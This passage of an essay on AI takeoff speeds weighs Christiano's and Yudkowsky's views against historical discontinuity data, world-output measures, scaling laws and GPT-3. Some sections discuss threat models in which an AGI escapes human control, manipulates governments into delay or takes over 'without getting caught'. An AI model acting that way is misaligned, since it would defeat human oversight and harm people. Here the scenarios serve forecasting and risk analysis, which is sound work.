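AI's contribution was small and uneven in 2025. The evaluation group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. These were early-2025 tools and most of the work was not AI research, but the result is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Google DeepMind also reported that year that AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models write and test programs, had sped up one component used in training Gemini by 23%. This shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. Gemini had helped speed up its own training, but halving the training time would take about seventy successive savings of 1%.

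Systems have become much more capable since then, but in September 2026 Chan and colleagues still judged them short of starting an intelligence explosion. AI has therefore been mediocre at improving AI for well over a year, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's figure of a month or an hour for that stage. He could reply that a system doesn't yet count as improving itself if people still do most of the work. The evidence still favours Christiano on the period before the crossover, because AI began to help with research long before it could take over the work. Nobody yet knows how long the first doubling after the crossover will take.

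## Do technologies usually improve in jumps?

Christiano's case for gradual progress depends on the historical claim that a technology usually improves without large leaps once many people are working on it. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, spent several years checking how often such leaps happen.

On 23 February 2018, a day before *Takeoff speeds* appeared, AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which listed arguments for expecting a jump near AGI and replied to each. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) said that much of the evidence existed only in personal conversations, and that years of debate had changed few minds. Christiano answered some of the same arguments, such as the human leap and the missing insight, but others were new. One was that a laboratory could make a huge number of copies of the first AGI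 almost at once. AI Impacts replied that people can copy any software, and that a new audio player causes no leap because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. This assumes, as Christiano did, that a slightly worse AI is already in wide use. Another argument was that a system must be good enough at every part of a job before it can take over the job, and by then it might be far better than people at some parts. For example, a self-driving car that is safe on all roads might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that new methods replace old ones all the time, so if this effect were strong, large jumps would be common everywhere.

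The group believed that jumps were rare, with an "extremely low base rate" across all technologies, and none of the arguments persuaded it that a jump was more likely for AI. But it had verified only about five jumps by then, and it called the question open.

### Counting the jumps

By April 2020 AI Impacts had a much longer list from its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, begun in 2015. The investigation measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend an advance arrives. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the device is 95 years early. The researchers counted anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one. They called a jump robust if they judged by eye that the earlier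 trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

The researchers looked for likely jumps rather than choosing technologies at random. They offered a bounty for suggestions, then searched for measures with usable records. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas, from cotton gins to particle accelerators. The trends contained 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

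The first telegraph cable under the Atlantic was among the ten. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, the group estimated the gain at 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the cable worked for only about a month, and a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

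Some famous advances did not amount to ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in a 2012 contest in which every other team mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it less than ten years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two earlier contests. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump as large as ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

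Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She also noticed that 15 of the trends had changed speed sharply, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace had not checked the pattern carefully, but if it is real, a jump in AI would suggest that faster progress will follow.

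### What counts as a jump

Whether an advance counts as a jump often depends on what the researchers measured and which curve they extended.

| Technology | Measure | Years of earlier progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Atomic bomb | Explosive power per dollar | No clear gain |
| Aeroplane | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic, 1919 | 351 |
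| Aeroplane | Airspeed record, 1903–1976 | 19 at most |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size, if growth was exponential | About 400 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size, if growth was already accelerating towards a limit in time | 11 or 13 |

Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, or about eleven more doublings. At one doubling every 500 years, that would have taken around 5,600 years, and AI Impacts estimates about 7,000. But the bombs were so expensive that they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

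AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers the possible explanation that progress is smoothest on the measures people care about most, which resembles Christiano's argument from usefulness. Governments care about a bomb's power per kilogram, but they care more about its power per dollar. However, the cost estimates are weak, and nobody had been waiting for atomic bombs to become cost-effective. Most physicists had thought them impossible until a few years earlier, and the United States started spending heavily as soon as it took the idea seriously.

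The wider data fit this explanation fairly well. Sixteen of the trends measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the rest. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and these had two jumps in total, neither large. This favours Christiano, since AI companies are trying to make their systems useful overall, but six trends is a small sample.

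Aeroplanes caused a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings because they couldn't affect it until they had enough range to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could do about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the fastest liners. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and aircraft kept getting faster for sixteen years before they had the range. When they first crossed, in 1919, they flew at about four times the speed of the best liner. Grace thought an observer could have seen a similar jump coming with intercontinental missiles, because rockets were improving faster than planes and a rocket has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. AI could likewise improve steadily and still have a sudden effect if it had to reach a certain level before it could do some important job by itself.

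### From beginner to champion

The same group also looked at how long AI takes to get from the level of a weak human to that of the best. Yudkowsky had long argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds, so AI should cross it quickly. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander contrasted this expectation with Grace's finding that chess programs had taken about fifty years to cross the human range.

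According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best humans. A 1957 program had an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, when the best human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. Programs gained about 43 points a year over that period and about 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558, so the pace seems to have changed little after programs passed the best humans. The 1957 rating is uncertain because AI Impacts took it from a chart whose source it could not find.

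AI took more than 30 years to cross the human performance range in Go, according to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and AI Impacts (2020) gives a similar figure for English draughts. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, although the starting point comes from private discussions with people who write StarCraft-playing programs.

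AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) dates the crossing to the three years from 2012 to 2015. The human range was also narrower. The group set the lower limit at around 81%, the average accuracy of five people it tested, and the upper limit at 94.9%, the accuracy of one trained annotator. If people competed at labelling photographs as they do at chess, a champion might have beaten the annotator's score and stayed ahead of the machines for longer.

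Mathematics is a more recent case, and it looks more like what Yudkowsky expected. In 2020, GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for the best school pupils. By November 2026, researchers had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. The period is much longer if it starts with the theorem-proving programs of the 1950s, but those programs never developed general mathematical ability.

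In 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that the time AI took to go from matching people to clearly surpassing them was getting shorter. He expected Christiano to accept this as one more trend to extend, so it would not help tell their views apart. Carl Shulman, a researcher who broadly shared Christiano's view, thought that AI taking decades to cross the human range in many fields was significant evidence that its development was smoother than human evolution. The older cases support him, but people did all the work of improving those programs, so the cases are a weaker guide to a period when AI does much of that work.

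### Aeroplanes, bombs and start-ups

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about history in September 2021, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano asked for an example of any other technology that had such a sudden effect.

Yudkowsky said he could just as easily have chosen the Wright Flyer as an example, since it flew where earlier machines had failed. He doubted that anyone in 1903 could have predicted it by looking for profitable industries that were already using its predecessors. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied that on Christiano's view, one would not expect the first flight to change the travel industry straight away. Many people were trying to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, and the Wright Flyer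 did not help with that until others had invested heavily in better aircraft. She added that, on this view, AI had already had its first flight, and Nate Soares of MIRI suggested AlexNet as the equivalent. The analogy does not show how long AI would take to make the equivalent of the progress from the Wright Flyer to the airliner, and a self-improving AI might do it much faster than the aircraft industry did.

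The atomic pile has a similar weakness as an example of a sudden change. Fermi's team took it past its threshold by adding one more layer of bricks, but the first bomb exploded over two and a half years later, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. Christiano thought the bomb was the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. The United States, which built it, accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and he thought the bomb needed several more years and tens of billions of dollars to significantly improve destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano wanted to dismiss the atomic bomb as well.

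Both sides drew on examples from business. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, said that if he gave the kind of jump Yudkowsky described more than a 5% chance, he did not see how to avoid giving the same chance to countless start-ups that promised to revolutionise their industries. He cited Peter Thiel, a hugely successful investor who believes in valuable secrets. As far as Karnofsky knew, none of Thiel's more ambitious ventures in physical technology had come close to its original vision. Yudkowsky answered that Steve Jobs had failed to find a successor 90% as good as himself, even though Apple could offer billions. If nobody among eight billion people came close to the best person, he saw no reason to expect any AI project to come close to the best one. He based the claim about Jobs on his memory of a conversation, and Richard Ngo pointed out that Apple's share price looked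 very healthy. Christiano saw no conflict with his own claim, which was about how technologies improve on measures that people track. He had never said that people's abilities were evenly spread.

### A base rate for AI

AI Impacts' figure of 32% is roughly an upper limit, since the group went looking for jumps. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, took a less selective list of 50 technologies and judged that 12, or 24%, had plausibly seen a big discontinuity. His judgements were quick, and some are doubtful. For example, he counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor in modern chips, as a possible big jump, but early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors. If only a third of his 12 passed a stricter check, the share would fall to 8%.

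Both figures are for a jump at any time in a technology's history, but for takeoff it matters whether one happens around the human level. In AI Impacts' average trend, large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years, which gives a 1% chance in any decade. That is probably too low for a field that changes as quickly as AI, because many of the trends include centuries in which little happened. Such jumps also accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, which is a better guide to the chance that one covers a given stretch of ability. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, started from an estimate of about 5% for AI. Before considering anything particular to AI, 5% to 14% seems a fair reading of the record.

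Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the particulars of AI should decide the matter, not the base rate for technologies in general. Someone in 1800 who learned that a new kind of physics would one day produce a bomb able to destroy a city could not have estimated its power from the history of steam engines and telescopes. He argued that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, so bridges and ships are the wrong comparison. Shah accepted that new physics would be a good reason to abandon the base rate, but he saw nothing comparable in AI, which looked to him like more of what already existed. Shulman added that a rare leap in algorithms would also have to coincide with the start of an intelligence explosion, which made the scenario even less likely.

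Yudkowsky had never relied on the history of other inventions. He discussed ships and bombs mainly to understand why Christiano found them relevant, and he thought people who liked smooth graphs could always find an industry that had one. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find. But he did not treat the base rate as decisive either. He gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, well above the base rate, partly because world output can fail the four-year-doubling test without any jump in the technology.

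## Is world output a good measure of takeoff?

Christiano's four-year-doubling test relies on world output as a guide to AI's other effects. Output has some practical merits. International bodies already publish it, it covers almost everything people pay for, and no laboratory can raise it by training a model to do well on a test. In 2021 Christiano said that money was the only general way to tell whether an advance was a big deal that people cared about. Without that measure, he said, every surprising result led to an argument about whether anyone had been trying hard, as had happened with Go.

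One of the first readers of Christiano's post doubted that using world output to measure takeoff would help settle the dispute. The reader wrote that economic progress may not track technological progress, so people could end up debating economics instead of what AI can do.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

Kokotajlo (2020) made the fullest objection two years later, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expected this to happen over a drawn-out period rather than on a single day. The point of no return might come when developers deploy a dangerous AI, when they finish training it, or years earlier if weaker systems have already caused things to go badly wrong.

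Advances in AI would cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and follow after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies have to design new products, test them and build factories. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is much too expensive for that, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. Kokotajlo thought that an AI with harmful goals might not need to seize power. It could encourage governments to keep ignoring the small group of researchers warning about it, since delay would then work in its favor. He also described ways people could bring about the point of no return themselves, for example if rival superpowers hoarded their best AI or if AI persuasion tools made it much harder for societies to think clearly about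 the problem.

He didn't consider these arguments conclusive, and accepted that growth might speed up years before the point of no return. But he claimed that the two are too loosely connected for one to be used as a measure of the other, and gave two imaginary cases in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In the first, weaker AI earns huge profits, many companies compete and everyone is alarmed, but new products take years to spread. World output is still growing at 3% a year when an AGI escapes human control, and growth then jumps to 300% without a period at 30%. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, although people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents, with little warning, but is too expensive to change the economy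 quickly. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow even though the decisive events were sudden.

By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products and could put each version to use in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This is a good answer to the argument from slow products, but a takeover that needs only one expensive AI could still come before growth speeds up. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later gave a rough estimate of 15% for a similar scenario, in which AI is adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. He did not go higher because developers train AI to do useful work and try to stop it from taking over.

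### Conquest before the Industrial Revolution

Christiano had described slow takeoff as similar to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that Europeans had done most of their conquering before world growth sped up. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and on the chart Kokotajlo used, world growth really picked up around 1850. He thought the rest of the world had passed its own point of no return by 1700, when world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend.

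A reader answered that growth was already extraordinary by then. The population of the United Kingdom rose from 2 million in the year 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500, or 0.14% a year, and then to 8.6 million in 1700, or 0.39% a year. Even the lower rate doubles a population every 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

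Kokotajlo replied that, by his own figures, an observer could not have been fairly sure that growth had changed until 1700, after the point of no return. The reader then scaled the history down to modern speeds. In this version, US output would double in 15 years and again in 7, and people would recognise a new era only at the end of the second doubling. Both found that plausible, and Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a long gap between losing control and faster growth. The acceleration also showed up in Britain long before it was obvious in world totals, which suggests watching individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced country would be a better measure.

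### Rules and slow adoption

Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend for a different reason. In September 2021 he argued that growth is limited mostly by permission and adoption, as with the wait for vaccine approval, so better technology makes little difference. A government that badly wanted to double its output could let people build more houses and open its borders, but governments do neither. Flawless machine translation would remove the language barrier to trade and hiring abroad but leave the legal barriers in place. He imagined a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car, but the same technology would end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

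He concluded that greater cleverness raises output only when it is enough to get around the rules. Output would therefore stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore regulators. There is some historical evidence for a delay even without regulation. As one of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out, the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt have written that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly restructuring, so a major new technology may at first reduce output.

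In 2018, Christiano agreed that companies are slow to adopt current AI and would adopt very powerful AI quickly, but he expected a stage in between when adoption takes an intermediate time. In 2021, he said output could still grow in factories, chips, power lines and the many other things that go into data centres. He thought steel production might stay flat because all the new capacity would go into making computers. The IMF's finding that demand for AI was already benefiting the technology industry's suppliers fits his prediction about where growth would start, although the effect on world output was still small.

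Even if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, that does not mean AI will improve suddenly. According to a comment on Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI*, someone who learns that AI will have trouble affecting the economy should start expecting a slow takeoff without economic effects instead of a slow takeoff with them, rather than a jump in what AI can do.

World output could jump suddenly even if AI improves steadily. Suppose the amount the world could produce by making full use of AI rises by 25% a year, but rules and slow adoption hold actual growth to 3%. In year 8 an AI becomes able to get past these obstacles, and output catches up to its potential within the year.

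| Year | Output if the world used AI fully | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 106 |
| 4 | 244 | 113 |
| 6 | 381 | 119 |
| 7 | 477 | 123 |
| 8 | 596 | 596 |

Actual output grows by 13% in the four years to the end of year 7 and then almost quintuples, so this takeoff fails Christiano's test by a wide margin. Yet AI improves without a sudden jump, and the output it makes possible doubles about every three years. If catching up took five years instead of one, output would grow by about 64% a year and the takeoff would pass, even with the same AI. The result depends on how suddenly the obstacles disappear. Five years is more plausible if catching up means building ordinary factories, while one year requires something closer to the molecular factories in Yudkowsky's stories.

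In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano raised his estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. He put almost all of that probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and less than 10% on more abrupt scenarios. He also thought that some reasonable measures of output might show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how they valued AI's work on improving AI.

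Prices cause a similar problem. In a $100 basket of goods, half the money might go to things AI can make and half to things it barely helps with. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper and the second half 10% cheaper, the basket costs $50 and the same money buys twice as much. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket still costs about $45, and the money buys only 2.2 times as much. A reader of Christiano's post used this kind of example to argue that output can fail to reflect enormous progress in whatever AI does best. If that were weapons design, output would be a poor guide to military power.

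### Measuring ability, technology or warning

Takeoff can also be measured by what AI is able to do, regardless of how the economy responds. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them, whether or not companies have put the AI to use. Davidson estimated that the second kind of AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the first. He gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. If the AI did what people wanted, its actual use might take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. If it didn't, its effects might arrive very suddenly once it began acting without permission.

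Unlike output, this measure separates ability from impact, but official statistics don't include it. It also depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson noted that machines may already do more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, using methods that come nowhere near doing all of them. His model is also sensitive to its inputs. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, it originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040, but newer evidence moved the date to 2030 or earlier.

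Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff predict little visible change while the software improves, followed by centuries of progress in months or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI must also automate the physical work of producing chips and other equipment, so they expect technology to speed up earlier and more gradually, though still to make the world unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster. Cotra's measure helps in judging whether a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage,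 since a six-month lead matters far more if it brings weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's. It may give no earlier warning than world output, because in a fast takeoff both would change late.

Kokotajlo wanted the definition to describe how well prepared people would be. He would call a takeoff slower the more it met five conditions before the point of no return: smaller AI failures that people could learn from, a variety of different AI systems, widespread alarm, progress spread across many projects, and a world that had already become strange. He admitted that these conditions lack precise criteria, but preferred sharpening the right definition to settling for a precise but wrong one. He also agreed with a reader that the share prices of AI companies are a better signal than world output, because investors try to look ahead. His own forecast depended on the definition. After the 2021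 debate, he gave a fast takeoff a 70% chance in the intuitive sense and about 85% by Christiano's test.

### What growth of 3% can show

The IMF forecasts world growth of 3% or slightly more for 2026 and 2027, which is typical of the years since 2010. These forecasts show that Christiano's four-year doubling has not begun, but they don't rule out that it will begin soon. If AI made up 0.1% of world output and tripled every year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. The first two increases would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

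The figures also give little evidence about who is right, because Yudkowsky expected growth to look normal until the end, Kokotajlo thought people might lose control while it still did, and Christiano placed the acceleration later, most likely in the 2030s. A sharp rise would be more informative. In 2021 Christiano thought the world would very likely see growth of 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said his own view did not rule this out, but that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would sound much more like Christiano's prediction. Ordinary growth can't support Yudkowsky as clearly, although it will count more heavily against Christiano the more capable AI becomes without noticeably raising world output.

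## How were GPT-3 and scaling laws read, 2020 to 2022?

Economic figures could not settle the dispute, but from 2020 researchers could measure AI systems much more precisely. They found that language models improve in a very regular way as they grow, and both sides soon took this as evidence for their view.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A model that typically gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a loss of about 1.6. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. With enough data,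 the loss followed a power law:

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whatever the model's size. The loss followed similar laws for the amount of data and computing power, some over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few per cent.

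The returns diminish steeply. The exponent for computing power is about 0.05, so ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. A scaling law is also just a curve fitted to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local model that can change with the conditions, not as a universal theorem.

The first big test came in May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind and 117 times as many as GPT-2. The loss stayed close to the power law as computing power increased another hundredfold. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Given some sums with their answers, for example, it would answer the next sum.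 It got 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10%. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. It also scored 65% on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, compared with an average of 57% for applicants. But it could not spell a word backwards, and on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another it did little better than chance.

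Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train larger models. For a tenfold increase, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. The earlier experiments had used mostly very small models, and a training schedule that made short runs perform worse than they could have. To check their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used the same computing power as Gopher and beat it on most tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla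 scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher.

The richest laboratories had therefore been training their largest models inefficiently for two years. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a wealthy industry can miss something valuable in its main line of work. But correcting the mistake improved the models moderately and didn't put one laboratory far ahead, as Christiano expected of most such discoveries.

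### Two readings of GPT-3

Christiano thought GPT-3 fit his expectations much better than Yudkowsky's. In late 2021 he wrote that its main lesson was that the trends would continue, though pessimists had expected, on weak grounds, that they would break. Language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, and each increase had made them somewhat better. GPT-3's average score across 42 tests also rose fairly steadily with model size. In the same discussion, someone who had plotted the record scores on one standard test of text prediction put GPT-3 one or two years ahead of the trend, far less than the ten-year jump that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

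The jump may have happened for the same reason as the one in Go. Companies could already afford training runs of roughly this size, but nobody had spent as much on a language model. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing power (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero three years earlier.

Yudkowsky was more impressed by how many things one simple network could do. Several of these abilities were nearly absent from smaller models, and nothing in the loss curve had shown that they were about to appear. He said that GPT-2 had shocked him and that GPT-3 was a further shock in the same direction.

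The writer Gwern Branwen pressed this objection by asking people who extrapolated loss along straight lines to say at what loss a model could break into computers, learn from examples or support a profitable company. Nobody could say. Yudkowsky agreed. He compared loss to brain size in human evolution, and said that people wanted to know when humans would land on the Moon, not whether brain size had stayed on trend. He thought the world could end even if some measures turned out, in hindsight, to have followed perfectly smooth curves.

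Christiano replied that he was happy to predict revenue, jobs or any benchmark people were already using, as well as the loss. He said Yudkowsky could suggest other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. Yudkowsky answered that the important milestones are hard to define before they happen.

Both men were mostly interpreting GPT-3 after the fact. Kaplan and colleagues had predicted the smooth fall in loss, in curves published four months earlier. But Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that a model of GPT-3's size would learn from examples in its prompt. The result confirmed that loss was predictable and showed that some important abilities were not, at least with the methods of 2020.

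### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern drew a bolder conclusion from the same results in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong version of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. The weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, although they can then scale up each part.

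Gwern's argument starts from what a model must learn to predict text. A model that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning spelling brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2, and people score about 0.7. As loss approaches the human level, mistakes that any reader would notice barely affect the average. A model that chooses "he" or "she" at random and one that always chooses correctly differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern concluded that the last few tenths of a bit contain most of what people mean by intelligence, such as reasoning about causes or working out what someone else knows. If he was right, a large improvement in ability can appear as only a small, smooth improvement in loss.

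Gwern was not convinced by this argument before GPT-3. He thought there might be too little text, or that the models might be too small to learn more than surface patterns, and he expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters.

The scaling hypothesis has mixed implications for takeoff. If ability comes mainly from scale, progress depends on spending rather than on one missing insight, and spending usually grows over years. But spending can also jump. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, and Gwern pointed out that governments and large companies could easily afford something a hundred or a thousand times bigger. He thought Google had the hardware, money and staff but didn't believe in scaling, and he described OpenAI's belief in it as a secret. Yudkowsky, following Peter Thiel, had accused Christiano of leaving out secrets similar to this one.

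The secret did not last, partly because OpenAI had published its evidence. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's follow-up of May 2022, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 within two years, and the scaling trends had continued. Gwern had thought GPT-3 unlikely to start an arms race, but an October 2025 note in the essay acknowledges that it roughly did. So OpenAI did get ahead by believing something its richer competitors doubted, as Yudkowsky's view allows, but they caught up before its lead became decisive.

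### Smooth error and sudden success

Loss can fall smoothly while success at a task rises steeply, because many tasks require getting several steps right in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability p^10, so an increase in p from 0.8 to 0.95 raises its success rate from 11% to 60%.

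| Success at each step | 1-step task | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see almost no successes until the model got about 95% of steps right, and then a rapid rise to reliable success, even though accuracy on single steps had improved steadily throughout. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model cannot notice and correct them. A model that starts checking its own work could improve more abruptly.

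This gives Christiano a good reply to Gwern's questions. The economy contains tasks of every length, so a model that fails at long tasks can already earn money on short ones, and its total usefulness rises gradually as it becomes able to do longer ones. The reply is weaker if one very long task matters more than all the others, such as taking over the world without getting caught. Success at shorter tasks would give little direct indication of when an AI could do that. Forecasters could still get some warning by measuring AI performance on each step, but only if they knew which steps the task involves.

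### Do abilities really emerge?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. On the MMLU benchmark, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only above a certain size.

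The most instructive example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which has broadly the same design but was trained with about eight times as much computing power, later did better than chance. An expert who saw GPT-3's result could reasonably have concluded that scaling had failed at this task, but PaLM showed otherwise within two years.

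Wei and colleagues already knew that scoring could exaggerate such jumps. On six of the tasks, the loss had been improving in small models while their scores stayed close to chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo centred their May 2023 paper on this point, asking whether emergent abilities were a mirage. In the abstract, which *Emergence* (2025) quotes at length, they argue that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, and that a linear or continuous metric shows smooth and predictable improvement instead. For example, if a model doing addition improves from getting each digit of a four-digit answer right 40% of the time to 70%, the share of whole answers it gets right rises from less than 3% to 24%. The ability then seems to appear suddenly if only whole answers are marked, even if accuracy per digit has grown steadily.

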